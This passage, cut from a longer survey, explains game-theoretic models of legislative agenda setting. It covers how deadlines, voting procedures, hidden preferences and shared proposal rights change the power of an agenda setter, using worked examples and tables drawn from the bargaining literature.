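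This number can be far too high. With a dollar, three voters, and a distance of one cent, the setter's gains are smallest when the voters hold the last cent in equal shares. She can take a third of a cent from one voter and split it equally among herself and the other two, so g is a ninth of a cent. R is 100 cents, so the formula gives 1,800 rounds, although she needs only three to take everything from consistent voters. The formula uses the smallest possible gain for every round, but she takes the largest she can get. It proves that some fixed number of rounds is enough, but it doesn't estimate that number well.

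### Taking away the last round

The alternative is a process with no set end. In *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, Anesi and Seidmann (2014) model committees that stop only when nobody is able or willing to change the default. With a single setter, this happens when she proposes to keep the default or the voters reject her proposal. The default then takes effect. Players care only about the final policy, and they all consider a process that never stops the worst result.

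Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, likewise let the setter continue until she can no longer replace the policy already approved. In the 2010 version of their paper, a rejection does not end the session, but the session may end by chance after any round. They focus on cases where another round is very likely. Their setter is also a voting member of the legislature.

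In both models, players never know that a round will be the last. Both pairs of researchers look for equilibria in which nobody randomizes and choices depend on the current default but not on how the group reached it.

The four-policy example can again serve as a test. The setter ranks the policies w, x, y, z, and in the majority relation w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. The other two results are that y beats w and z beats x. Without a last round, one solves the game default by default:

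- At w, the setter has her favorite and keeps it.
- At x, she proposes w. Voters know that she will stop there, and a majority prefers w to x, so it passes.
- At y, a proposal of w fails because a majority prefers y. A proposal of x fails too, because x would lead to w. So y stays.
- At z, proposals of w and x both fail because both lead to w, and everyone prefers z to w. A proposal of y passes because y will last and a majority prefers it to z.

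| Default | One round | Three or more rounds, known end | No last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | y |
| z | y | w | y |

So from z, the setter gets w with three rounds or three thousand, but only y if there is no last round.

A known last round matters because of voter 2. Her first choice is x, and in that round she would help voter 1 replace y with x. The setter's success in earlier rounds depends on that step. Without a last round, the setter can never assure voter 2 that x will survive, so voter 2 rejects x to avoid ending up with w, her last choice.

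In Diermeier and Fong's model, voters would not give in even if they expected the setter to get from y to w eventually. Suppose everyone expects x to pass now or in the next round, and w to pass one round after x. Rejecting x now delays both steps by a round. The delay matters if the session ends right after this vote, which would leave y in place instead of x, or right after the next vote, which would leave x instead of w. These two events are almost equally likely, so the value of x cancels out, and each voter is in effect comparing y with w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y, so they reject x, and they would do the same in every later round.

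### The stable set

A general rule lies behind these results. One policy dominates another if the setter and a majority of voters both prefer it. A stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined in their 1944 book on game theory, is a set of policies with two properties:

- No policy in the set dominates another policy in the set.
- For every policy outside the set, some policy in the set dominates it.

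With a single setter and no ties, there is exactly one such set. A policy can dominate only policies that the setter ranks lower, so we can build the set by working down her ranking. In the example, w goes in first because nothing dominates it. It dominates x, so x stays out. Only x dominates y, and x is not in the set, so y goes in. Because y dominates z, z stays out. The stable set is w and y, the two policies that stay in place once the group has reached them.

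If there is no last round, the final policy is the initial default if that is stable, and otherwise the setter's favorite among the stable policies that a majority prefers to the default. Diermeier and Fong (2012) established the link between the stable set and the lasting policies for players who are patient enough and don't randomize. Anesi and Duggan (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, extended it to every voting rule and to players who may randomize.

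The result for the four policies also holds when voters remember the past. Anesi and Seidmann consider a version in which players can respond to the whole sequence of earlier defaults. With one setter, the possible final policies must then satisfy a somewhat different condition, but in this example only w and y satisfy it.

The rule implies that a majority never ends up with a policy it likes less than the initial default. With a known end, by contrast, the setter could lead three unwilling voters from z to w. The rule also prevents her from building on a series of gains. Suppose there is a ladder of 100 policies on which only the next rung up dominates each policy. With 99 rounds and a known end, she can climb from the bottom to the top. With no last round, the top rung is stable, the second is not, the third is, and so on down. She can climb one rung from an unstable rung and can't climb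 at all from a stable one.

### Voters who protect one another

When the decision is about money and no round is the last, voters have a selfish reason to look after one another. In an example from Diermeier and Fong, a setter and two voters, A and B, divide $10 in whole dollars. The default gives the setter $3, A $3 and B $4. A proposal needs two votes, and the setter has one.

In a single round, the setter takes B's $4. A still has $3, and since indifferent voters vote yes in this model, the proposal passes. The setter ends with $7.

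With no last round, A would reject the same proposal. Once B had nothing, the setter could propose to take A's $3 as well, and B would have no reason to object. A is safe only if B has at least as much as A does, because otherwise B would be the cheaper ally for the setter's next proposal. The setter can therefore reduce B's share only to $3, which leaves the setter with $4, a gain of just $1. Although neither A nor B cares about equality, the policies that last treat them equally.

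This result is less secure than the one for the four policies, because it depends on how voters treat ties. Diermeier and Fong write that none of their qualitative results require indifferent voters to vote yes. Anesi and Seidmann dispute this for the division of money. If people can divide the sum in any way and an indifferent voter may vote no, there are lasting policies in which the setter shares everything with just one voter. For instance, if B votes no whenever she would end up with nothing either way, A can safely accept $3 while B gets nothing, and the setter again gets $7. Diermeier and Fong also mention equilibria with randomized proposals in which the setter eventually takes the whole sum. They argue that these disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to discuss a change at all.

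Voters can also protect one another where there are no ties. In another of Diermeier and Fong's examples, five members decide which of five local projects to fund. Member 1 is the setter, and the default is to fund nothing. Suppose each project is worth $100 to its own member, and projects 1 to 5 cost every member $1, $2, $4, $8 and $16 respectively. A proposal needs three votes to pass.

In a single round, the setter funds her own project and the two cheapest others, 2 and 3, which leaves her with $93. But with no last round, members 2 and 3 would reject that plan because the setter could cancel their projects afterward. Members 4 and 5 would help her do it, since they would be paying for three projects and have none of their own. To get anything passed, she has to fund project 4 as well, which leaves her with $85. Then only member 5 has no project, and the setter can't find a majority for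 canceling the others. The group as a whole gains from the extra project, since each project is worth more than its total cost.

The same kind of protection can prevent overspending. Diermeier and Fong consider a setter and two voters who decide how much of a benefit to produce and how to divide it, sharing the cost equally. Suppose each unit is worth $1 to whoever receives it, and producing X units costs X²/48 dollars in total. The default is to produce nothing.

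With one round, the setter has to compensate only one voter for that voter's share of the cost. She ignores the other voter's share, so she chooses 36 units, which cost $27. With no last round, her supporter will not let her exploit the other voter. She has to compensate both, so she takes the full cost into account and chooses 24 units, which cost $12. Choosing 24 units maximizes the group's total gain. The table shows each player's gain after paying her share of the cost.

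| | Units produced | Setter | Supporter | Other voter | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One round | 36 | $18 | $0 | −$9 | $9 |
| No last round | 24 | $12 | $0 | $0 | $12 |

Here the setter's inability to commit to future decisions makes voters more careful about what they accept, and the group as a whole is better off. The other voter avoids a $9 loss, while the setter gives up $6. By contrast, economists often blame waste on policymakers who can't make such commitments.

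### Several rounds, one round, or no end

In the published paper, Diermeier and Fong conclude that the setter "would prefer to limit his ability to reconsider". This is true if the alternative is an endless process, but a setter who could choose any number of rounds would choose more than one. Three of the examples illustrate this, with the entries for money showing what the setter ends up with.

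| Example | One round | Two rounds, known end | No last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four policies, starting from y | x | w | y |
| Dividing $10 | $7 | $10 | $4 |
| Five local projects | $93 | $99 | $85 |

With two rounds, the setter can do what voters fear in the endless process. When dividing the $10, she takes B's money in the first round and A's in the second. B votes yes in the first round because B will end with nothing even if that step fails. In the projects example, the setter first passes the plan for projects 1, 2 and 3, then cancels 2 and 3. Members 4 and 5 support the first step because the plan with all three projects would pass in the second round if they refused.

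Ali and colleagues prove the general pattern in their Theorem 8, for finitely many policies and players who are never indifferent. The setter does at least as well with more rounds as with fewer, and at least as well with a single round as with an endless process. The second part holds because in a single round she can choose any policy that a majority prefers to the default, while in an endless process she can choose only those that are also in the stable set.

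By the same theorem, either the number of rounds makes no difference from any default, or there is a default from which the proposer does strictly better with two or more rounds than with one, and strictly better with one than with no last round.

To find such a default, take a case where a second round helps her. Then for some default, her favorite improvement, a, is a policy that she and a majority would replace again. If a isn't stable, the original default works, because an endless process would give her something worse than a. If a is stable, we can use a itself as the default. An endless process would stay at a, while a single round would give her a better policy, b. Because b dominates a and a is stable, b can't be stable. Something therefore dominates b, and a second round would give her a policy she likes even more. In the four-policy game, a is y and b is x.

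If a second round never helps the agenda setter, one round always takes her to an unimprovable policy. Nothing dominates such a policy, so it is stable, and she gets the same result when no round is the last. This happens in the variant of the four-policy game where every voter likes x best.

The setter therefore loses power when voters can't foresee a round after which she must stop, not simply because a policy can be reconsidered.

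### Which negotiations have an end

The model with a known end suits a policy for a particular date, such as the budget for one fiscal year. If a month remains and each vote takes at least two days, there can be at most 15 rounds. The setter and the voters may not know at first exactly how many rounds there will be, but they know the rounds will end.

The endless model suits policies that remain in force until somebody changes them, such as social security, which Diermeier and Fong mention. Anesi and Seidmann show that when there are finitely many policies and no ties, their results also hold if each round's winner takes effect at once and the players are patient. One can then think of a round as a year, with each year's policy as the default for the next.

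Ali and colleagues reply that legislatures don't have to vote on a permanent policy as a whole. They can pass a separate policy for each future date, each with its own deadline. The US tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, for example, were set to expire in 2010. Before then, Congress extended them to 2012, in effect changing the tax rates it had already set for the years in between. This argument works well for policies with dates attached, but it seems less convincing for an entitlement that a legislature rarely reopens, because voters have no particular date to reason back from.

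Anesi and Seidmann report that the European Union's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80 percent of its decisions without a final vote. The European Commission makes the proposals but has no vote, much like the setter in the basic model. The Council does take final votes on urgent matters, so it may resemble the endless model on ordinary business and the model with a known end when time is short.

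An uncertain deadline protects voters only if it stays uncertain until the end. If everyone learns the deadline with enough rounds left, the setter can do as well as if she had known it all along. Three rounds of notice are enough when the decision is about dividing money and a proposal needs no more than two-thirds of the votes. Ali and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, since even short notice leaves time for three votes if voting is quick. It is more demanding in a legislature where each bill has to spend weeks in committee.

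In the four-policy game, the setter would get w from z even with two rounds of notice. Once the notice came, she could get w from any default except z, from which she could get only x. She would therefore propose y before the notice, and voters 1 and 3 would pass it because they prefer w to x. With one round of notice, she would get only y. If z were still the default when the notice came, the final policy would be y, but replacing z with y earlier would let her go on to w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they would keep z until the notice.

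A setter who faces no natural deadline has a reason to create one. Ali and colleagues suggest that she might stir up a sense of crisis or attach her policy to something that already has a deadline, such as raising the limit on government debt. She must not be able to move the deadline herself. In Diermeier and Fong's model, the setter would like to promise to leave an approved policy alone, but nobody would believe her because she would gain by breaking the promise. Voters would have just as little reason to believe in a deadline that she could extend at will.

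The voters may have the opposite interest. In the four-policy game starting from z, the outcome is w if there is a deadline at least three rounds away and y if there is no deadline. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y, so if the group could vote on the deadline before the talks began, a majority would reject it.

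## The default, the final vote and hidden preferences

A group that is stuck with a deadline might try to limit the setter through its procedure instead. Under the amendment procedure, the setter gets from z to w by replacing the default twice on the way. But Ali and colleagues prove that she doesn't need the default to change, provided she can choose each proposal as she goes.

### Rules about when voting stops

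Under the closed rule, the initial default stays in place until a proposal passes, which ends the process. In the four-policy example, the setter can move the outcome from z to w with the fixed list w, x, y, proposed in that order. She doesn't need to commit to the list in advance, because she would choose the same proposal in each round anyway. In the last of the three rounds, only y beats z, so she proposes y. In the second, voters expect y if they reject her proposal, and only x beats y. In the first, they expect x after a rejection, and w beats x.

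The proposer gets y with one round, x with two and w with three, as she does under the amendment procedure. But with fixed lists, the amendment procedure yields only x. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) traces this difference to the work of Miller and Banks.

Under the open rule, the setter may "move" the current default instead of proposing a new one. If the motion passes, the group adopts that policy and adjourns. This option doesn't help her. For example, with y as the default and two rounds left, moving y would end the process at y, while continuing would give her w.

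Theorem 7 of Ali and colleagues covers all three procedures and many mixtures of them. A proposal may carry an adjournment provision, which ends the voting if the proposal passes, and the rules may restrict which proposals can carry one. The theorem requires that the setter can always offer every policy without the provision, or every policy with it. It also assumes finitely many policies and no ties. The final policy is then φᵀ(x₀), the same as under the amendment procedure, where φ is the setter's favorite improvement and is applied once for each of the T rounds. This holds for any voting rule, as long as φ is defined to match it.

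The proof adapts the induction for the amendment procedure. With t rounds left and p as the default, φᵗ(p) is again the best outcome for the setter that the voters would accept. She can get it in two ways:

- She can propose φ(p) without an adjournment provision, and the remaining t − 1 rounds will take it to φᵗ(p).
- She can propose φᵗ(p) with an adjournment provision, and the voting ends there.

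Voters face the same choice between final outcomes in both cases, so the same people vote yes. Since the rules always permit at least one of the two proposals, the agenda setter gets φᵗ(p).

The record of votes can still differ when the final policy is x under both procedures. With two rounds, the setter has to pass y before x under the amendment procedure, but she can pass x immediately under the closed rule because she can't change it afterward.

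The condition on what she may offer matters. Ali and colleagues describe a menu on which w, y and z always carry an adjournment provision and x never does. Starting from z, the setter gets only y, however many rounds she has. To pass w, she would need voters to expect x if they refused. But x can't beat z in the last round, and passing y ends the voting, so y can never become a default for x to replace. If x passed earlier, she would replace it with w, so voters 2 and 3, who prefer y to w, reject x.

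Ordeshook and Schwartz criticized earlier theories of agenda control, arguing that many congressional agendas are not amendment agendas. Theorem 7 answers part of that objection for a setter with real-time control, since adjournment rules make no difference to her. The theorem does not cover a rule that brings back the original default at the end.

### One bill and a last vote

The US Congress has such a rule, because a finished bill must still beat the status quo. Suppose z is the current law in the four-policy example. Only y can beat z in the final vote, so a vote to amend the bill to w or x is in effect a vote for z. The setter therefore gets y, no matter how many amendments she can offer.

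In any other choice problem, too, a single bill gives the setter only φ(x₀), which she could get with one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. In the earlier example, three voters initially share a dollar as $0.50, $0.30 and $0.20. The setter takes the whole dollar with three rounds of the amendment procedure, but only $0.50 with a single bill, because two voters must do at least as well under the finished bill as under the original division.

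The last vote on a bill protects voters because no proposal follows it, so rejecting the bill leaves the original default, z, in place. Having voters choose between each proposal and z is not enough to protect them. Every vote under the closed rule takes this form, yet voters pass w, which they all like less than z, because rejecting w leads to another proposal.

### Several bills before a deadline

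This protection disappears if the legislature can pass another bill on the same subject before the policy takes effect. Once the legislature has enacted y, the next bill has to beat y in its final vote, not z. A second bill can replace y with x, and a third can replace x with w.

This is why Ali and colleagues treat each round as a separate bill. Each bill adds one application of φ, because the amendments within a bill can't produce an outcome that would lose the bill's final vote. Sophisticated voters 1 and 3 support all three bills, because rejecting one would leave them with x instead of w.

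Thirty amendments to one bill therefore count as one round, while three short bills count as three. One can judge a setter's power in a legislature like Congress by counting the bills on the subject that the legislature could pass before the policy takes effect. If each bill takes months, the setter has little more power than she would with a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, even if members vote on amendments every day.

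Legislators sometimes welcome the chance to revisit a policy. Senator Dianne Feinstein said that the expiry dates in the original Bush tax cuts were "critical to my decision to support this legislation", because they would let Congress revisit the cuts. In the model, though, the setter needs such chances to steer the outcome.

A group could protect itself by holding a final vote between the current law and the original default just before the policy takes effect. In the example, everyone would choose z over w, so the setter could do no better than y, however many bills she had passed. Voters 2 and 3 would gain from this rule, but Voter 1, who prefers w to y, would lose.

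### When the setter doesn't know what will pass

So far, the setter has known which proposals would pass. If she doesn't, she can learn from rejections, but voters then have a reason to reject proposals they like in the hope of a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a setter who needs one voter's approval but is unsure of that voter's ideal point. Policies lie on a line. The first proposal the voter accepts takes effect permanently, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Delay makes an agreement less valuable to both, but only slightly if they are patient.

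In the simplest case, the voter has one of two possible ideals. For example, policies run from 0 to 100, with the default at 0 and the setter's ideal at 100. The voter's ideal is 60 with a probability of 85 percent, and otherwise 40. Each player's loss is the distance between the policy and that player's ideal. A voter at 40 would accept anything up to 80 rather than keep the default, and a voter at 60 would accept 100.

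A setter who knew the voter's ideal would therefore propose 80 to a voter at 40 and 100 to a voter at 60. But a voter at 60 prefers 80 to 100, so she would like the setter to believe she is at 40.

The economist Ronald Coase described a similar problem in 1972 for a monopolist who sells a durable good. After selling to the keenest buyers at a high price, the monopolist would want to cut the price to attract the rest. Patient buyers expect this and wait, so the monopolist is in effect competing with its own future offers, and the high price fails from the start.

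Suppose the setter proposes 100, expecting only a voter at 60 to accept. A rejection would then convince her that the voter is at 40, and she would propose 80. A patient voter at 60 foresees this, rejects 100 and waits. If the setter only ever lowers her proposals, she ends up with about 80 from either voter. With one proposal she could have asked for 100, which would be worth 85 on average, so being able to propose again leaves her worse off.

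### Starting with a low proposal

She can avoid this by starting low, with a policy just under 20. A voter at 60 is willing to reject it if she expects 100 next, because she is about as far from 20 as from 100. A voter at 40 accepts it, because rejecting it would make the setter think the voter was at 60 and propose 100 from then on, which a voter at 40 likes even less than the default. So after a rejection, the setter is sure the voter is at 60 and has no reason to propose less than 100. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this leapfrogging.

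The setter loses a good deal from this when the voter is at 40, since that voter would have accepted 80. In return, she gets 100 instead of 80 when the voter is at 60. With patient players, the exchange is worthwhile if the probability that the voter is at 60 is above 75 percent.

A monopolist can't use this method, because all buyers prefer lower prices and would take the first offer. The method works with policies because a voter at 60 considers 20 too small a change.

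| What the setter does | Policy if the voter is at 40 | Policy if the voter is at 60 | Average value to the setter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposes once, knowing the voter's ideal | 80 | 100 | 97 |
| Proposes once, not knowing it | 0 | 100 | 85 |
| Makes proposals that only fall | 80 | about 80 | about 80 |
| Leapfrogs | about 20 | 100 | about 88 |
| Commits to 100, then 80 after a long wait | 80, but late | 100 | 91 |

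In the last row, the wait halves the value of an agreement, so a voter at 60 gains nothing by holding out for 80. The late agreement with a voter at 40 is worth 40 to the setter. So in this example, a setter who could commit would do better by committing than by leapfrogging.

If the probability of 60 were above about 86 percent, the setter would be too tempted to propose 100 immediately. In Ali, Kartik and Kleiner's equilibrium for this case, she proposes 100 first and leapfrogs only some of the time after a rejection. If the players are patient, her payoff is almost the same as if she leapfrogged from the start.

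### How much commitment is worth

Their main theorem covers a voter whose ideal policy could lie anywhere in a range and whose loss grows with the square of the distance from that ideal. Their benchmark is a setter who lets the voter choose either the default or any policy between some minimum and the setter's own ideal. They assume that no other one-time arrangement would be better for the setter, which is true, for instance, if her loss is linear or quadratic and the voter's possible ideals follow something like a bell curve.

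A setter who could commit to a whole sequence of proposals would do no better than this benchmark. Suppose a delay reduces the value of an agreement to a fraction s of its value now. Both players are then indifferent between the late agreement and a lottery that gives them the same policy now with probability s and the default otherwise. Any sequence of proposals is therefore equivalent to a menu of lotteries that the setter could have offered at the start.

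By the theorem, if equilibria exist and the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which a setter who can't commit gets almost as much as the benchmark. Suppose the best minimum is 60. Voters with ideals below 30 prefer the default of 0 to 60, and those with ideals above 30 prefer 60. In one such equilibrium, the setter first proposes keeping 0 for good, and voters between 0 and 30 accept because nothing she would propose later suits them better. She then proposes a policy near 100 and lowers her proposals to 60 in small steps. Voters between 60 and 100 accept something close to their ideals, and those between 30 and 60 accept 60. She can stop there because every voter she still hopes to win over will accept 60.

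There can also be an equilibrium in which the proposer skips the first step and her proposals only fall. She then compromises so quickly that the outcome is almost exactly a patient voter's ideal. A voter at 35 ends up with about 35 instead of 60. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner conclude that the outcome can depend on norms, meaning which kind of bargaining the two sides expect. Norms have no such influence when preferences are known, because there is then only one equilibrium outcome, a 2002 result they cite from the political scientist David Primo.

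The theorem also applies to a committee under majority rule if its members know one another's ideals and the setter learns only whether each proposal passed. The median member then plays the role of the single voter.

### Several voters with private information

In Evdokimov (2024), *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, the setter sees how each voter votes and learns from it. She wants the largest policy she can get. All the voters want some increase from the default of 0, and a larger one if an underlying state is high than if it is low. Each voter receives a private signal of the state, which may be wrong, and the setter receives none. The first proposal to get the required number of votes takes effect, and again there is no last round.

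If a proposal needs q votes, the decisive voter is the one with the q-th highest ideal. Suppose she would accept up to 40 in the low state and up to 100 in the high state. A setter informed of the state would get exactly those amounts. Evdokimov asks how close an uninformed setter can come when signals are almost perfect and everyone is patient. The analysis is limited to equilibria in which proposals essentially never rise, so it leaves out leapfrogging.

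If all the signals are equally precise and a proposal needs at least two votes, the setter can get almost as much as if she knew the state. She first proposes a policy close to 100. The decisive voter and the next keenest voter each vote yes only if their signal is high, while the others ignore their signals. If both vote no, the setter concludes that the state is low and proposes about 40. If they split, their signals cancel out, and she makes the same proposal again.

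In the high state, these two voters might both prefer 40 to 100 and could get 40 by voting no together. But each expects the other to have a high signal and vote yes, so voting no alone would only cause a delay. Voters in the four-policy game have the same problem when they try to keep z.

The setter may do worse if one voter who is at least as keen as the decisive voter has a much more precise signal than the rest. That voter's no is enough to convince her that the state is low, so the informed voter compares each proposal with 40:

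- If she is the decisive voter, her ideal in the high state is 50. She is indifferent between 40 and 60, so the setter can get only 60.
- If she is a keener voter with an ideal of 75, she prefers 100 to 40, and the setter can still get 100.
- If the decisive voter is the informed one and would accept at most 70 in the high state, her ideal is 35. She prefers 40 to anything higher, so the setter gets 40 in both states, as Coase's argument would suggest.

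In general, let L and H be the most the decisive voter would accept in the low and high states, and let k be the informed voter's ideal in the high state. The setter can then get at most the smaller of H and 2k − L in the high state, or L if L is larger.

Requiring more votes can help a setter who doesn't know the voters' preferences, though it can never help one who does. Take the first of the three cases, where the informed voter's ideal is 50, and suppose one more vote is needed. The new decisive voter would accept up to 30 in the low state and 90 in the high state. The informed voter now expects 30 after a rejection rather than 40. Since 30 is farther from her ideal, she will accept 70 instead of 60. The setter gains 10 in the high state and loses 10 in the low state, so the higher quota helps her if she thinks the high state is more likely.

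Repeated proposals can also help or hurt her. With the original quota, they give her 60 in the high state and 40 in the low state. With a single proposal, she could ask for 100 and risk getting nothing, or settle for 40. She prefers a single proposal if the probability of the high state is above one half.

These figures are the most the setter can get, and Evdokimov notes that the model has many other equilibria. To keep the analysis manageable, the model also assumes that each voter is replaced after every round by an identical voter with a new signal. The results are stronger evidence that hidden information can fail to protect a committee than that the setter will usually win.

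### Two tries at a referendum

Rosenthal and Zame (2022), in *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, study a setter like the school board in the one-round model. The setter is unsure what voters want and can make a second proposal if the first fails. They find that the setter never does worse with two chances than with one, whether or not voters look ahead.

This seems to conflict with the example in which repeated proposals cut the setter's average from 85 to 80. But Rosenthal and Zame's model has a known last round and, as Evdokimov notes, no penalty for delay, so the setter can waste the first round and then make the proposal she would have made if there were only one round. Without a last round, she can never convince the voter that she won't lower her proposal again.

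In the example with ideals of 40 and 60, suppose there are two rounds, no one loses by waiting, and the voter's ideal is 60 with probability 85 percent. The setter can then leapfrog and get 88 on average instead of 85. The voter may benefit too. If her ideal is 40, the outcome is about 20, which she prefers to the default, and if it is 60, the outcome is 100 either way. Rosenthal and Zame likewise find that voters may gain from a second proposal, because their interests aren't directly opposed to the setter's.

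In this example, the setter would do better against a naive voter, who doesn't look ahead, than against a sophisticated one, who does. She could propose 100 and then 80 to a naive voter and get 97 on average. If the two ideals were equally likely, she would average 90 this way, but she would get only 80 from a sophisticated voter, which she could get with a single proposal. Rosenthal and Zame find that for some other distributions of preferences, the setter does better against sophisticated voters.

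### Hidden preferences and an evolving default

In these models, as in the theory with known preferences, a known last round helps the setter, and she can exploit the fact that voters can't rely on one another.

The setter's greedy strategy does not carry over to hidden preferences, because it requires her to know which policies a majority prefers to each default. It also never has her give something up early to gain more later, whereas she does this when she leapfrogs, starting with a proposal far below what some voters would accept. It is not always possible to predict a single outcome, since the same setter and voters may have several equilibria.

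It is less clear how hidden preferences affect the central result, that a setter with enough rounds gets her favorite policy whenever the problem is manipulable. The models with hidden preferences have only one issue and no payments, so the setter would usually fall short of her ideal even if she knew everything. Voting in these models also ends as soon as a proposal passes. Theorem 7 shows that this is harmless when preferences are known, but its proof relies on the setter knowing what each vote will lead to.

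If a passed proposal became the next default instead, a voter who accepted it would reveal something about her preferences, and the setter could use that information against her in the next round. Voters would have a new reason to reject early proposals, and the setter would have more votes to learn from. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner leave this case to future work and note that research on evolving defaults has generally assumed everyone's preferences are known.

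## Sharing the right to propose

In all of these models, a single setter makes every proposal. If she gives up even one, the outcome can change. With the original four policies, z as the default, and three rounds of the amendment procedure, the setter gets her favorite, w, if she makes all three proposals. Suppose instead that she makes only the first two, and one of the voters makes the last.

If voter 2 proposes in the last round, she will keep x, her first choice, if it is already the default. She will replace y with x, and she will replace w or z with y. The final policy can therefore only be x or y. The setter and voters 1 and 2 all prefer x to y, so the setter proposes x in the second round and it passes. The table gives the result for each possible last proposer.

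| Who makes the last proposal | Final policy |
| --- | --- |
| Setter | w |
| Voter 1 | z |
| Voter 2 | x |
| Voter 3 | y |

Each of them gets her own first choice, though not from every default (starting from y, voter 1 would get only x). This suggests that the last proposal matters more than the earlier ones.

### The last proposer

*The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2004) studies committees whose members make proposals in an order that everyone knows. The default changes as in the amendment procedure, and proposers also vote.

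If there is a Condorcet winner, sharing the right to propose makes it more likely to win. Once somebody proposes it, it becomes the final policy, because a majority prefers it to any other outcome and will vote accordingly. So it wins if it is the favorite of at least one proposer. It also wins if a majority of members can propose, because at least one of them must prefer it to the outcome that would otherwise result. On the line from 0 to 100, a single setter at 80 could keep a default of 60 forever. If the voter at 50 could make just one proposal, the policy would move to 50.

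The result is very different for local projects, where there is usually no Condorcet winner. Suppose five members each want a project worth $100 to them. Everyone shares the cost of whatever the group builds:

| Project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to each member | $6 | $9 | $11 | $12 | $13 |

The default is to build nothing, and member 5 makes the last proposal. If there is only one round, she needs two other votes, so she adds the two cheapest projects to her own. Members 1, 2 and 5 each gain $72, and members 3 and 4 each lose $28.

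With two rounds, members 3 and 4 can anticipate this. If either of them proposes first, she proposes building only project 5, which gives her nothing but cuts her cost from $28 to $13. Members 3, 4 and 5 vote for it, and member 5 then leaves it in place. If member 1 goes first, she can do better by proposing projects 1, 2 and 3, knowing that member 5 will replace this package with projects 1 and 5 in the last round, with the votes of members 1 and 4.

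| First of two proposers | What the group builds | Cost to each member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Projects 1 and 5 | $19 |
| Member 2 | Projects 2 and 5 | $22 |
| Member 3, 4 or 5 | Project 5 | $13 |

With three rounds, the group builds only project 5, as long as nobody proposes twice in a row. If member 1 is due to propose second, for example, everyone else expects to pay for her project as well as member 5's, so the first proposer can find a majority to prevent this.

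The starting point can still matter when so few members propose. If the law already funded project 2, and members 1, 3 and 5 proposed in that order, the group would end up with all three of their projects. But Bernheim and colleagues prove that only the last proposer's project is funded, whatever the starting point, if more members propose than are needed for a majority, or if the last proposer also proposes in an earlier round. They assume that each project costs less than the combined projects of one member fewer than a bare majority, and that any bare majority would gain from building its own projects together.

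Everyone except the last proposer would then have been better off if the group had never met. In the example, giving more members the right to propose also leaves members 1 and 2 worse off, since each would have gained $72 from a single proposal by member 5.

In a large group, a few rounds are usually enough for the last proposer to get her own project and no one else's. Suppose there are 101 members, any project costs less than any two others together, and nobody proposes twice in a row. With three rounds, the last proposer gets this outcome under at least 99.5 percent of the possible orders of proposers, whatever the default.

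The last proposer can get her way even if members don't know the whole order of proposers in advance. When proposers are chosen at random, she succeeds with a probability of at least 99 percent if members learn who each proposer will be one round ahead, and learn by the start of the third-to-last round when the process will end. If members have no warning at all, her power can disappear, just as a single setter's can.

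When the group divides a sum of money, the last proposer gets at least half. She needs the votes of only half the other members, and the half with the smaller shares can't hold more than half the money. Bernheim and colleagues find equilibria in which she gets only half, but these depend on indifferent voters sometimes voting yes and sometimes no. If indifferent voters behave consistently, she gets nearly everything in a large group, even with only two rounds.

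So the setter in the earlier models doesn't need to make every proposal. In these settings, she could give up all but the last proposal and lose little or nothing if enough other members made proposals.

### When the first proposal to pass is final

Under the closed rule, the first proposer has the advantage instead of the last. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2014), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, model a legislature dividing a dollar, where the first proposal to pass ends the process and the dollar loses value with delay.

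Suppose Alice proposes today and everyone knows that Carol will propose tomorrow, in the last round. Carol would then keep the whole dollar, because the others have nothing to gain by refusing. Everyone except Carol therefore expects nothing if Alice's proposal fails, so Alice can keep the whole dollar. Under the amendment procedure, Carol could take it from her in the next round, but here the bargaining ends when Alice's proposal passes.

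The argument also works without a last round. Suppose Alice had to give Bob a cent for his vote even though he can't be the next proposer. Bob must then expect more than a cent from Carol in some situation, to make up for the delay. Carol would pay him that only if she couldn't find cheaper votes, so somebody who can't propose after her must expect even more from the proposer who follows. The payments would keep growing until one exceeded the dollar, which is impossible.

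If a proposal needs q votes, the first proposer takes everything whenever members can rule out at least q people as the next proposer, even if they don't know who it will be. This happens when all proposals must come from a small committee, or when parties take turns and no party is too large. Rules that seem fair because they give everyone a turn can therefore produce very unequal outcomes. When the process has no last round, the result depends on the assumption that members respond only to the current proposal and what they know about future proposers, not to how others voted in the past. Without that assumption, almost any division could be an equilibrium.

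Less predictability leaves the proposer with less. The table shows what she keeps, on average, with three very patient members and majority rule.

| What members know about the next proposer | First proposer's share |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67 percent |
| One member is ruled out, the other two are equally likely | 78 percent |
| Who it will be | 100 percent |

Experimenters have since tested this prediction in the laboratory.

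Letting other members amend the proposal also reduces the first proposer's share, whereas amendments strengthen a setter who makes all of them herself. In one version, some randomly chosen members must each either agree to bring the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment. If everyone is patient, the proposer splits the dollar almost equally with these members, so if there is only one, that member gets about half.

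When several people can propose, whether a passed proposal ends the process can determine who gets the money. Ali and colleagues found that this made no difference with a single setter, since the same person made both the first and last proposals.

### A new dollar every period

A third possibility is that each decision takes effect immediately and becomes the default for the next period. Kalandrakis (2004), in *A three-player dynamic majoritarian bargaining game*, analyzes three legislators who divide a new dollar every period, forever. In each period, a randomly chosen legislator proposes a division, and if it fails, they repeat the previous period's division. In the equilibrium he finds, eventually the proposer takes the whole dollar in every period.

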